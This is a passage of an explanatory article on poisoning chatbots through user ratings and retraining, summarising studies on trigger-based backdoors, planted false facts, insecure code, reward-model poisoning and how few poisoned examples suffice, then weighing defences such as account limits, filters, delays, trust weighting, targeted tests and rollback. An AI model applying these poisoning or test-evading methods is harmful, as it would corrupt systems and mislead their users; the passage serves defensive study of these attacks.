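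In the first test, the attacker had privileged access and wrote the training answers directly. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

An ordinary user had less success:

| What the ratings promoted | Chosen over a proper answer | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
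| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so 51% means the model's answers had moved to near chance, not that it had adopted the claim. False facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers, even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false facts appeared 16% of the time.

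The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared when the model was simply asked to write a program. The code turned off a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers, but otherwise worked as requested. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new.

The model's score on a short general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9% in the privileged experiment and to about 60% with ordinary ratings, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed a problem.

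Most of these results come from KTO, a training method that uses single likes and dislikes. With direct preference optimisation, Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. They call the effects comparable, but the attack looks much weaker with this method. They couldn't test the private safeguards of commercial systems.

### Is it the number of poisoned examples or their share?

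A few hundred hostile ratings might corrupt a model even among millions of honest ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that adding clean data gives surprisingly little protection. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger is called a backdoor. A hundred documents weren't enough to create one, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

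The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the attack needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 among 100,000. Other formulas might fit equally well, but the extra clean data clearly had little effect. In all these experiments the attacker wrote the poisoned text, so an ordinary user would probably need more examples.

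In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered preference data to make models mention a company or political topic after a trigger. As the poisoned share of the data rose from 0.01% to 5%, each extra percentage point multiplied the frequency of these mentions by roughly the same factor.

The two findings are compatible because Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples within one dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, raising the share from 0.01% to 5% also raises the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 5,000. Souly and colleagues varied the number and the share separately, so their study is better evidence about which one matters. Hillel and colleagues also found that the number mattered most. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, their model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

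The distinction matters for a developer who trains on small, recent batches. Suppose a chatbot receives a million ratings a week, and an attacker adds 200 within five hours:

| Training batch | Poisoned ratings | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole week | 200 | 0.02% |
| Those five hours | 200 | 0.67% |
| A random tenth of the week | 20 | 0.02% |

If the effect depends on the attacker's share of the ratings, the five-hour batch is over 30 times as exposed as the weekly one, and random sampling doesn't help. If it depends on the number of the attacker's ratings, the two batches are equally exposed, and sampling a tenth of the ratings forces the attacker to submit ten times as many. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable precaution for a company with more ratings than it needs. It is less suitable for rare languages or subjects, where the developer needs every example.

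Smaller updates to the weights also make poisoning harder. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples at different learning rates, which set the size of each update. When they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. But the model would also learn more slowly from honest users.

Clean data probably helps more when it directly contradicts the poisoned data. If thousands of people ask about the safety of a common medicine, their ratings will count against a false answer. Hardly anyone will rate answers about a small company's accounts, and a million ratings of poems and recipes won't do much to correct a false answer about those accounts.

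### Does old poison age out?

Retraining on new conversations sometimes removes the effects of old poisoned data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Llama, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples. A developer who trained on 10,000 new examples a day would reach that number in ten days. But a backdoor planted during pretraining faded much more slowly when the researchers continued training on ordinary text.

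Training directly against the unwanted behaviour was faster. Souly and colleagues had taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Training on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. However, they already knew which behaviour to correct, unlike a developer who hasn't discovered the attack.

Replaying old conversations can train the model on the same poisoned example repeatedly. If a developer trains on the last four weeks of conversations to cover rare requests, and retrains weekly, a poisoned example can appear in four training runs. With a five-hour cycle and the same window, it could appear in 134. Long-term replay from a permanent collection is more dangerous, because an attacker's example that looks unusually good might stay in the collection for years. The developer should therefore choose permanent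 examples from trusted sources rather than from highly rated conversations.

The problem can also carry over from one round of training to the next when a model trains on its own answers. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small shopping agents every night on the attempts that a separate model had judged successful from users' reactions. The training data included only the 150 newest examples, so older ones soon dropped out. In one version, the judge mistook polite thanks for success, and three of five agents collapsed after training on such failures on the first night. None of the simulated users was hostile. The damage probably lasted because each agent's poor attempts became the next day's training examples.

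A simple model shows when poison fades. Suppose a share *x* of a chatbot's answers on some subject is affected. After each round of retraining, a fraction *s* of the effect survives, and training on the chatbot's own affected answers adds back a fraction *m*:

*x*(next) = (*s* + *m*) × *x*.

If *s* is 0.8, the problem roughly halves in seven rounds when *m* is 0.1 and nearly doubles when *m* is 0.3. How honest users react largely determines *m*. They will complain about gibberish, so training will suppress it. But they may well accept insecure code that runs, and their approval then reinforces the behavior the attacker introduced.

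Poisoning is especially persistent in a reward model because the model keeps scoring new answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned comparisons, equal to 1–5% of the original number, to the training data for a reward model and a chat model. They then repeatedly trained the chat model on its own highest-scoring answers. In attacks meant to produce praise for a chosen company or group, the models trained on one of the two datasets gave that praise in at least 95% of their answers after three rounds. This was another privileged attack, in which the researchers wrote the poisoned answers.

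### Limits, filters and delays

The simplest defence is to limit each account's influence. If the developer uses at most five ratings per account in each training run, an attacker who needs 200 ratings must control 40 accounts. The limit also stops honest heavy users from dominating the data, but it discards some of their useful feedback. An attacker who can easily create accounts will get around the limit, so it works best alongside checks for accounts that act together.

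Filters can easily catch the kind of abuse that Tay posted, but planned poisoning is harder to spot. Baumgärtner and colleagues think detection would be ineffective against their poisoned answers because they made them so similar to the originals. Checking what an example would teach the model is more promising than guessing who is hostile. A security scanner can reject insecure code even if many people liked it, and a search can check a surprising claim about a company. These checks cost money and find only the faults that someone has thought to look for.

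Baumgärtner and colleagues also suggest training the reward model and the chat model on data from different sources. When they used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked a poisoned answer until most of the answers were poisoned. Kongsilp's judge was frozen, so the agent couldn't change how it was judged, but the judge still misread polite users. A frozen judge will also become outdated as requests change. Nie and colleagues at Meta give predicted user reactions only a secondary role, which should also limit the effect of hostile ratings.

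Delaying the use of new ratings gives the developer time to find fake accounts and check claims. At the slow rate of change assumed earlier, the error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points for each day the data are out of date, so a two-week delay adds 0.14 points. At the fast rate, it adds 1.4 points. The delay would probably be acceptable for a general chatbot, but Cursor would lose the on-policy data that its five-hour cycle is meant to provide.

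### Honest users who look like trolls

Trust weighting gives less influence to users whose ratings seem unreliable. One of Ju and colleagues' methods scores each example as

trust = α × (trust in this example) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other examples).

If a rating looks fairly plausible (0.6) but the user's other ratings average 0.2, its combined score with α = 0.5 is 0.4. The developer discards examples that score below some threshold.

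Such filters also discard good data. In the test with ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples that Ju and colleagues' best filter removed were mislabelled, even though half the users were trolls. Hostile users are probably much rarer on most chatbots, so more of the data a filter removes would be good. If 1% of 100,000 users are hostile, a filter that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest users would remove 900 hostile users and 4,950 honest ones.

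A filter meant to exclude hostile users will also exclude some honest ones, and they won't be a random sample. Suppose it excludes anyone who disagrees with the model on more than 30% of ratings. Most honest users disagree 10% of the time, but speakers of a rare dialect disagree 40% of the time because the model often misunderstands them. The filter excludes them all, so the model never learns from their complaints, and they exceed the threshold again in the next round. The filter could also exclude people who bring new kinds of requests, although retraining is supposed to help the model adapt to them.

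A developer can reduce this risk by comparing users with others who send similar requests and by having people review a sample of the excluded conversations. It should also measure how many users each filter removes in each language or region. If the filter must stay strict, the developer can pay trusted speakers of the dialect to rate answers. It can't do this for every small group, so some honest people will still lose influence.

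### Tests and rollback

General tests before release are poor at detecting poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean data as unpoisoned ones. In most of Fu and colleagues' tests, a poisoned model's behaviour changed by less than 2% when the trigger was absent. They also taught models to be less helpful when a request gave the year as 2024 or 2025. Two of the models were about as unhelpful when the year was 2026 or 2027. A backdoor could therefore pass every test before release and take effect only later.

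More targeted tests are more likely to catch poisoning. The developer can look for subjects that suddenly attract many ratings, ask the old and new versions about them and examine any differences. It can also have both versions write code and compare how often a scanner finds security flaws. The test questions and answers should come from staff or trusted experts, because anything taken from the log may be poisoned too. But no set of tests can cover every trigger.

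If an attack gets through, the developer can return to an earlier version. Suppose the developer discovers insecure code three weeks after an attack, having released about 100 versions, one every five hours. If the fault persists in every version after it first appears, the developer can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first bad version, and repeat. Seven tests are enough to find it.

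Restoring the version before the faulty one removes the fault, but also removes up to three weeks of legitimate improvements. The developer must also delete the hostile ratings from the log and the replay collection, and replace any reward model trained on them. Otherwise the next retraining run could reintroduce the fault.
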